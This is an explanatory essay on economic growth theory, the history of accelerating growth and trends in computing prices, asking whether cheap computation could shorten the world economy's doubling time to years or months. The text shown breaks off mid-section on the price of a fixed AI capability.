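# Falling computing costs and the speed of economic growth: how short could doubling times become?

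## Growth rates, doubling times and the argument from cheap computation

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, fast enough to double in a little over two decades. In its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*, the International Monetary Fund projected growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. For most of a century, the price of computing power has fallen far faster than most other prices. Some economists and computer scientists suspect that this fall will eventually speed up growth across the whole economy. If machines came to do most of the work that people now do, and kept getting cheaper, output might double in a year or two, or in months. Many other economists expect a much milder effect, and some expect little more than a one-time gain.

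### Output, growth and doubling

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians first add it up in current prices, so the total rises with inflation even when production stays the same. Real output is the total with those price changes removed, as Callen explains in *Gross Domestic Product*. If GDP in current prices rises by 8% while prices rise by 5%, real output has grown by about 2.9%.

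The growth rate is the yearly proportional rise in real output. Formulas mostly use a continuous rate, g, which compounds at every instant instead of once a year, so output after t years is its starting level times e^(gt). The doubling time in years is then the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. The yearly and continuous rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the difference increases as growth gets faster. For example, a continuous rate of 0.45 raises output by 57% over a year.

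| Growth per year | Continuous rate g | Doubling time | Output per person after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 0.046 | 15 years | 2 |
| 15% | 0.140 | 5 years | 8 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 32,768 |

The last column assumes a constant population. It also shows why the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from the future level of income rather than the growth rate. A country needs to grow only 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, though that outcome sounds bold. At 16.6% a year, which might sound like a strong boom, it would be ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. This arithmetic is only a check on intuition. Moll and Imas doubt that such growth is near, but they point out that nothing in standard growth theory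 caps the rate at single digits.

### What output depends on

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest version has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, and a common form of it is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output and A stands for the level of technology. Double both inputs and output doubles, a property that economists call constant returns to scale. Double capital alone and output rises by only 23%. Ten times the capital gives twice the output, and a thousand times gives about eight times. These are diminishing returns: each further machine adds less than the one before, because the same number of people must run them all.

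The exponents are also the input shares, the fractions of national income that go to each input. In a competitive market, a firm pays each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. Under this formula, workers then receive 70% of national income, called the labour share, and the owners of capital receive 30%. The input shares also show how much growth in each input adds to output growth. If capital grows by 10% a year while labour and technology stay constant, output grows by about 3%. If capital growth then slows to match output growth, output growth keeps falling. If capital and labour both grew by 10% a year, output would also grow by 10%.

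A society can accumulate capital by setting aside part of this year's output and turning it into more machines. It cannot increase its labour in the same way, or not at any comparable speed. In standard models, investment alone therefore runs into diminishing returns, and lasting growth in output per person has to come from better technology. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that growth per person and the labour share have both stayed roughly steady in industrial countries for about two centuries. They add that this pattern describes particular countries in a particular period and is not a law of nature.

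The effect of one input becoming very cheap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and the cheaper input takes a growing share of spending as its price falls. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, so spending shifts towards the input that has not become cheaper.

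### Four outcomes under one name

"Growth explosion" can refer to at least four different paths, and people who argue about it are sometimes arguing about different ones.

The mildest outcome is a one-time gain in the level of output. Software, for example, accounts for about 2% of the American economy, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist that draws on work by the growth economist Charles Jones. If all software became free, people would use much more of it and output would rise, but growth would return to its old pace once they had all the software they wanted.

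A large one-off gain in output can produce a temporary burst of growth if it happens quickly enough. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider a case in which machines do nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost but cannot do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Output ends up a hundred times higher. If adoption takes ten years, output grows by 58% a year; if it takes twenty, by 26%; and if it takes fifty, by less than 10%. The hundredfold gain depends on practically unlimited machine effort on the automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the world's computing hardware at the time of writing could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

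The growth rate might instead rise to a permanently higher level. In the economist Robin Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output grows at 4.3% a year before machines replace workers and at a continuous rate of 45% a year afterwards. The doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months and stays there as long as computers keep getting cheaper at the same pace.

The growth rate could instead keep rising, and Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways this could happen. In one, growth speeds up without limit but output stays finite at every date, as it would if the growth rate rose by one percentage point every year forever. The other is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If an economy grows at 3% today and its growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, its first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the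 one after that about 4. Output would become infinite in year 33, which is impossible in a real economy, so the growth rate must stop following this pattern before then.

In the first few years, a burst of growth, a faster exponential and a rising growth rate could all look much alike in the statistics. The usual definition of explosive growth does not separate them either, because a single year of fast enough growth satisfies it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not count.

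### The argument

Cheap computation has not shortened doubling times so far. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Nordhaus (2017) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that fast progress in computing has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", because people cannot eat electronic output and making things takes energy, materials and labour as well as information. The argument that cheap computation will shorten doubling times to a few years or less therefore needs more than the price trend. The full argument has five premises.

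1. Growth has accelerated before. Davidson describes world output as growing much faster now than at earlier points in the last 10,000 years, and Hanson divides that record into a few growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth such as farming and industry. This premise carries less weight than the others. It removes the presumption that 3% is a natural speed, but the mechanism could work without any precedent. Historians would undo it by showing that the early figures are too poor to reveal an acceleration. They could also trace the acceleration to a cause that has since ended, such as populations that grew whenever output did.

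2. Computation gets cheaper much faster than other goods, and continues to. Nordhaus puts the average fall in the cost of a standard computation at 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Hanson assumes only that computer prices halve every two years, and gives this unusual price trend as the main reason for treating computers apart from other capital at all. A lasting stall in chip technology would defeat the premise. So might a shortage, because "the price of computation" covers several things: the purchase price of a fixed amount of computing power, the rental price of using it for an hour, and the price of a fixed capability, meaning what it costs to have a computer do a given task to a given standard. Rents can rise while manufacturing costs fall, and better software can make a task cheaper on hardware whose price has not moved.

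3. Computation comes to do the work of labour. The argument needs labour-like computation, which can take a worker's place in a task, so that more of it acts like more workers. No dramatic invention has to mark its arrival. In a model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from Hanson, a machine able to replace a worker may be feasible for years while no firm buys one, because its rental price is above the wage. Once the price drops below the wage, firms build such machines in quantity, and labour becomes an accumulable input. The premise fails if running a machine that matches a worker stays dearer than hiring the worker. It fails too if computers keep needing people to choose the problems and judge the answers, in which case more computation means better tools for the same workforce. Jones's example is a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still decides which matrix to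 invert.

4. The remaining inputs do not hold output back. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a chain of such weak links, in which unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output limited by the rest. A bottleneck task of this kind might be one that only people can do, or one that the law reserves for them. Land and energy could play the same part. Trammell and Korinek show that if production depends on a fixed resource with poor substitutes, that resource eventually halts growth and its owners collect nearly all the income. Two findings together would be fatal here: an elasticity of substitution below one, and some essential tasks or materials that machines can never supply more cheaply.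 Spending patterns offer an earlier sign. If computation's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, it is behaving like a complement.

5. The process lasts long enough to matter. Growth stays high only if machines continue to get cheaper or better, perhaps because they take over the research that improves them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) frames part of this as a rate of return: when cumulative research effort doubles, how many times does the supply of automated research labour double? If the supply less than doubles, every further advance costs more than the previous one paid for, and progress loses speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) predicts a path of roughly that shape, a possibly dramatic speed-up that settles into a steady rate somewhat higher than today's. Slow adoption could do similar damage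 by spreading even a huge gain over many decades. Moll and Imas add conditions that growth models tend to take for granted: customers must be able to buy the extra output, firms must want to invest in producing it, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value along the way. Growth figures may be slow to settle the matter. In a preliminary draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti simulated one future that ends in explosive growth, another in which a few human tasks drag growth down for good, and a third in between, and for the first 75 years output per person was remarkably similar in all of them.

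## How growth has accelerated in the past

Growth must have sped up at some point. People need some minimum income to stay alive, so incomes cannot have been rising at the modern pace for very long. The development economist Lant Pritchett made this argument in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), and it also works with world averages. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, puts income per person at about $2,140 in 1950 and $6,100 in 2000 (in 1990 prices), a rise of 2.1% a year. Going backwards at that rate, income drops below $400 a year, a common estimate of bare subsistence, around 1870. People lived long before then, so growth must once have been much slower. Population growth must have been slower too, because at the 1950–2000 rate of 1.8% a year, humanity would have consisted of a single couple around the year 800.

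This proves that growth accelerated, but not whether it jumped between a few steady rates or climbed along one smooth curve. The two possibilities lead to different forecasts, and choosing between them requires data from long before anyone kept national accounts.

### Estimating output before 1800

De Long starts from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person, which begin in 1820. For earlier dates, De Long multiplies population by a guess at income per person. The population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993): 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750.

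Income is harder to estimate. The usual assumption is that better technology in farming societies fed more people without making them much richer, a pattern named after Thomas Malthus. De Long still teaches it that way in *WEEK 2* (2026), a set of notes for a graduate course. For the 1998 estimates, De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth at the time. The resulting estimates for years before 1500 all lie between about $330 and $530. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a simpler method for 10,000 BC, multiplying 4 million people by $400 each to get a world output of $1.6 billion.

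So the early output figures are population figures in another form. De Long's method counts a population error twice, once in the number of people and again in their income. De Long prefers a version of the series that multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist then, but admits that the size of this correction is somewhat arbitrary. Output rose about 2,200-fold between the year 1 and 2000 with the correction, and 560-fold without it.

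The population figures are weak too. Most published estimates agree with each other, but De Long warns that this does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". Ben Garfinkel reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Fairly small errors in the population estimates could change whether growth appears to have accelerated. On the standard figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, then about every 1,130 years until 1500, which looks like an acceleration. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the doubling times would be 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed down. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a reply to Garfinkel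 that an error of a factor of 1.5 could make this difference, and he thought the real errors could easily be larger.

### Separate growth modes

Hanson's growth modes come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a paper that Hanson revised several times. The revision of May 2000 uses De Long's preferred series, with different population estimates before 10,000 BC, and fits it in two ways. Hanson favours the fit with three modes:

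| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold (over growth in animal brain size) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

The last row looks odd, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years and industry did not begin in 2020. Both numbers come from the way Hanson blends neighbouring modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

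(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the two modes, x and y, add up. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to the bigger mode, while an a near zero makes the change gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. During a change, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so when x and y are equal, the economy grows at about half its eventual rate. In a March 2000 message to a mailing list, Hanson used this to explain why a world economy doubling every 15 years was consistent with a mode that doubles every 6.3 years.

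The other fit is a plain sum of four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspects it only smooths the transition to industry. The two fits match the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% for three modes and 1.8% for four.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three ratios in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the four-mode fit, which matches the data almost equally well, gives a much wider range. Its speed-ups were roughly 150-, 270-, 15- and 4-fold, which would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about five weeks, three weeks, one year and four years, respectively.

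The sample is also tiny. The three-mode model contains only two economic transitions, and the third ratio compares human output with the size of the largest animal brains, which is not a measure of output. Even if all three ratios were independent draws from the same distribution, a fourth would have an even chance of falling outside their range, and the ratios need not come from one distribution. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why successive modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed.

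The timing is even less precise, because Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and the answer depends on how one counts them. Hanson's forecasts also changed between versions, starting with *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short mailing-list post. Hanson's announcement of the March 2000 revision and the abstract of a later version from the same year give only rough magnitudes. IEEE Spectrum later published a popular account, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

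| Version | Next doubling time | When the next mode arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Post of June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| Revision of March 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| Revision of May 2000, three modes | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072; by another count 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| Revision of May 2000, four modes | About three weeks to four years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
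| Later version, 2000 | Days | Within a century |
| IEEE Spectrum article | A week to a month | Already overdue, or by about 2075 |

In the same month as the 1998 post, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) presented a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment. It put the switch to fast growth at yet another date, roughly a century and a half away.

### One accelerating curve

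The rival reading replaces the modes with a single formula. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot introduced it in *Doomsday* (1960), an article in *Science* on 2,000 years of population figures. In the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it is

g = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or economy, g is its continuous growth rate, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, it is hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The time left until then is 1/(B × g). A population growing at 2% a year with B = 1 has 50 years to go. Von Foerster and colleagues arrived at Friday 13 November 2026, and Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that they were joking.

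In 1993, Kremer proposed a mechanism for accelerating growth. Everyone can use an idea once it exists, so a larger population improves technology faster. In a Malthusian world, better technology soon leads to more people, who then have more ideas. In the simplest version, output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below one because land is fixed. If income per person always returns to subsistence, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to P, the growth rate of population is too, which is the formula above with B = 1. Kremer estimated B at 1.22, using population data up to 1960.

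Roodman, an economist then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output and added randomness. The earlier fits treated every departure from the curve as a temporary error. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so a plague or an early invention can delay or speed up history by centuries. Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, the model gives B = 0.55, give or take 0.05. Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles, but the simulated histories vary widely. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and has still not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

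Roodman's model predicts that output will almost certainly become infinite, even though it includes chance, which he had hoped would make this avoidable. Starting from output in 2019, the model puts the median year of this explosion at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that it never happens at about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe in infinite output and treats the result as a sign of instability. In one simulation that included natural resources, the boom used them up and output collapsed.

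A small example from Roodman shows why standard growth theory tends towards this result. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, each input then grows by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. This acceleration can happen even if each discovery makes the next one harder, because a bigger economy can spend more on research. Economists usually produce steady growth in such models by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

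### Doubts about the curve

The simplest objection is that growth stopped accelerating. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses De Long's figures, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *Phase transitions and AGI* notes that Kremer's mechanism explains this break quite well. The mechanism requires extra output to lead to more people, but in the twentieth century people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

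Roodman's own checks show the same break. When the model simulates 1820 using only data up to 1700, actual output lies at the 95th percentile of the results. In the same exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output is also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, all four observations have come out low. If the curve were right, the misses should be scattered at random. If industrialisation was a single large step, one would expect a long run of high observations followed by low ones, as happened here.

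Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel finds "approximately nothing to suggest" that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. If anything, the better-grounded data, including recent archaeological series, count slightly against such a trend.

Poor data also weaken the case for the rival theory of separate growth modes. Christiano replied that people believe in separate modes largely because of a traditional sense that farming and industry were sharp breaks, and that a model with several modes ought to fit better anyway because it has more adjustable numbers. AI Impacts, a research group that works from De Long's series, offers seemingly firmer evidence of a sharp break. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. But this doubling reflects a rise in estimated population from 7 to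 14 million, which falls within the part of the data that Garfinkel traced to one paragraph. The same series also appears to support the smooth curve, since growth rates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to size (B = 1), although any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion. He is right, so rejecting Kremer's value of B = 1 does not rule out acceleration. But Roodman conceded the larger point that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

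In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) questions whether growth is exponential at all. The paper studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists usually use as a stand-in for technology. In the United States, it has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. Productivity had therefore doubled after about 40 years, and the growth rate had halved because the same yearly increase was being added to a total twice as large.

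Philippon fitted an additive and an exponential model to data from 1947–1983 and used them to forecast 1984–2019. The additive forecast stayed close to the data, while the exponential one was far too high. Across 23 countries over 129 years, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

The yearly increment has rarely changed. British income per person shows one break between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830, and American productivity shows one around 1930, which Philippon connects with the spread of electricity. This looks more like Hanson's history than Roodman's, since nearly all the acceleration happens at a few breaks. But between breaks the growth rate falls towards zero, whereas in Hanson's account it stays constant. The evidence before 1890 covers only one country's income, so it cannot settle what happened in the farming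 era. The evidence from the period with good data, however, is a serious problem for the view that technology speeds up its own progress.

### Predictions that have come due

The population curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted reaches infinity in 2026, when the world has a little over eight billion people. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for output, which had an average error of 10%, reaches infinity in 2004. Roodman's median date, based on related data, is 2047, so the date depends heavily on the method and on where the series starts.

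Roodman's range for when the curve reaches infinity does not begin until 2031, but the curve already implies a growth rate for today. With B = 0.55 and 21 years to go until 2047, that rate is 1/(0.55 × 21), or about 9% a year. The IMF's figure for 2026 is 3.0%. Slow decades can occur by chance, so this does not refute the model, but the gap is large. Keeping B but starting from 3% growth moves the date when the curve reaches infinity to the late 2080s, and each further decade without acceleration would push it back again.

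Hanson's three-mode fit is easier to check, because it has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020. Growth should have been about 5.5% that year and should be 5.7% by now. De Long's allowance for new goods adds about 0.7 points a year to the series Hanson used, but even with that allowance, actual growth is only 3.7%, below the series' 4.6% for 1950–2000. The world economy therefore slowed during decades when the model predicted faster growth. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which circulated in 2004, still described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

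Hanson ran a test of this kind in the May 2000 paper, using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the following century. Output grew 37-fold. The four-mode model predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-mode model, which yields doubling times of weeks, was less accurate, predicting 22-fold growth. Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates more reliably than dates, but the years since suggest that the growth rates are doubtful too.

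The same paper notes that several observers, among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected desktop computers to match the raw processing power of the brain around the mid-2020s, and possibly to replace most human labour. Hanson added that output might by then double every year, and perhaps far more often. Output still takes more than two decades to double. This reflects an error in timing more than in the growth model, since computers have not replaced most labour. Kurzweil was also wrong in January 2001, when, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he thought the American economy would within a year be able to grow by more than 3.5% a year without inflation. Growth has averaged closer to 2% since.

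None of these failures makes 3% a natural limit. The world economy grows about forty times as fast as it did in Hanson's farming era, and an extrapolation from 1500 would have missed nearly all of that increase. History is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but very poor evidence about when the next change will come or how large it will be. The projected doubling times measured in weeks rest on a handful of ratios.

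Kremer's mechanism is probably the more useful idea, because it explains both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration ended. Growth sped up while higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, and this stopped when families became smaller. Growth could accelerate again only if some other input did the work of people and multiplied as output grew. Karnofsky similarly argues that if better data showed no smooth acceleration in the past, the theoretical case for explosive growth would lose some support but still stand.

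## How fast computation has become cheaper

Computation is the most likely candidate for an input that could do people's work and multiply as output grows. Factories can make more of it, and its price has fallen for about eighty years. Estimates of how fast the price falls range from 3% to more than 90% a year. Much of this range comes from confusing the purchase price, the rental price and the price of a fixed capability, and some of it comes from using different units.

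### From clerks to microprocessors

In 1909, the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk took nine minutes to add up a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses that comparison in a price series that runs from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006 and covers 253 devices.

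The unit of computing power is the speed of a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compares them by addition time and treats multiplication as repeated addition. For later machines there are broader measures, such as a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

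power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The top line measures how much information each operation handles. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. That average is about 16 seconds for the person with pencil and paper. For modern computers, Nordhaus uses the time they take to run standard sets of programs, including a chess program and a weather model.

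Small errors could build up when several measures are chained together over a trillion-fold change. As a check, Nordhaus had an ordinary personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, and the chained index gave 410 billion. The figures from before 1945 are much rougher, and estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three.

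To get from computing power to its cost, Nordhaus spreads each machine's purchase price over its working hours and adds operating costs. He assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. Because he keeps these assumptions constant, the series mostly follows purchase prices.

Work that took a clerk 278 hours by hand cost about $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006, a computer could do it for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar, so the price had fallen by a factor of seven trillion, or 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of the fall came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and until the 1940s computing improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, while the American army's best operator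 of an electric calculator took 120.

According to Nordhaus, the cost of computation has fallen since 1945 at a continuous rate of 45% a year, which is easily mistaken for an ordinary percentage. It means that the price falls by 36% each year and a dollar buys 57% more computation. For AI chips between 2023 and 2025, a dollar bought 49% more computation each year. A fixed amount of computation therefore cost 1/1.49, or 67%, of what it cost a year earlier, a 33% fall in price. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 1.49, or 0.40, so the price halved every 0.693/0.40 = 1.7 years.

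Nordhaus's later figure of 53% a year for 1940–2014 is labelled a decline in cost, but it seems to measure growth in computation per dollar. A price that fell by 53% every year would have dropped by 24 powers of ten over that period, and the vertical scale of the accompanying chart covers only 16. If computation per dollar grew by 53% a year instead, the price dropped by 14 powers of ten, which fits the chart. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* likewise interprets a 55% rate from an earlier version of the series as growth in performance. On this reading, the price of computation fell by about 35% a year. Relative to wages, computing power became cheaper at a continuous rate of 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War, compared with 6% a year for electricity in its first half-century.

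Official price indexes show a much slower fall than Nordhaus's estimates do. Between 1993 and 2004, the US index for personal computers and workstations fell at a continuous rate of 31% a year after inflation, compared with about 57% in Nordhaus's estimate for computing power between 1990 and 2002. One reason is that a computer's price covers more than its processor. A Dell desktop that cost $809 in late 2005 had a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered disks, ports, software and assembly, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Nordhaus's series may itself understate progress, because no machine of 1950 could have run the tasks in a modern test at any price.

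Cheaper computing did little for growth at first because computers were a small part of the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of progress was worth roughly twenty times as much to the economy by 2000. Meanwhile, the computing power available per hour of work rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the century and 2005. Nordhaus thinks the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost.

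### The slowdown in ordinary processors

Nordhaus's 2007 series ends just after an important change in chip technology. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, a regularity called Dennard scaling. Once that ended, heat kept chips from running at higher speeds, and manufacturers added more processing cores instead. Multiple cores can do many tasks at once, but they do not necessarily finish a single task sooner.

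Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They matched scores on an industry benchmark with processor prices from retail and hobbyist websites. Prices fell by 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and 3% in 2015–2022. The paper gives these rates as base-10 logarithms, so they appear there as 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4%.

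The last figure averages four measures that moved in different directions. The cost of throughput when running many tasks at once kept falling by 9% to 11% a year. The cost of speed on a single task involving decimal numbers rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton mention demand from AI and pandemic supply problems as possible causes of the slowdown, but it began before the pandemic.

Computing had also started to move to graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games but suit machine learning because they perform many simple calculations in parallel. Their cost per calculation fell by 28% a year between 2006 and 2015 and by 17% a year from then until 2022. The overall trend therefore depends on how much of the world's computing GPUs do, and Coyle and Hampton had no data on this. If the GPU share had reached 5% by 2022, the combined price would have fallen by 4%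 a year after 2015, compared with 17% a year if the share had reached 50%.

### What a dollar of AI hardware buys

Estimates of the quantities sold now exist for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI combined these with prices for 24 chips and divided the total computing performance sold in each quarter by the total amount buyers paid. Popular chips therefore count for more than chips that were good value but sold little. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

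The rise was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Existing chips hardly got cheaper. Nvidia's H100, from the previous generation, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Almost all the progress came from replacing one product with a better one, so a trend fitted to three years of data depends heavily on when a new generation arrives.

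However, a comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore bought 37 times as much computation after nine years, an increase of 49% a year.

The three records can now go into one table, all in the same units:

| Hardware and period | More computation per dollar, per year | Fall in price per year | Time for price to halve |
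|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1945–55 (Nordhaus) | 57% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 46% | 1.1 years |
| CPUs, 2000–05 (Coyle and Hampton) | 57% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| CPUs, 2005–15 | 23% | 19% | 3.4 years |
| CPUs, 2015–22 | 3% | 3% | 21 years |
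| GPUs, 2006–15 | 39% | 28% | 2.1 years |
| GPUs, 2015–22 | 21% | 17% | 3.7 years |
| AI chips bought 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 33% | 1.7 years |

The rows measure slightly different things. Epoch AI uses the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, and the price of the chip without the server around it. Peak speed probably overstates the performance of chips built for one kind of arithmetic. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fall in computing costs ended around 2005, or that it has been perfectly steady. Costs also fell slowly in some earlier decades, and the rate recovered when a different kind of machine took over. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, puts the long-run increase at about 50% a year for six decades. That average is reasonable only for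 someone who keeps switching to whichever type of chip is improving fastest.

Purchase prices also include the seller's profit. Google's AI chip, the TPU v6e, provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition reduced that margin, the purchase price could fall for a while without any advance in technology.

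### The price of a fixed capability

Buyers of AI mostly want a task done, and the amount of computation needed for a task is falling too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of reaching a given score on three tests of language models: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from the Internet Archive, multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on a test, and fitted the equation

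log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

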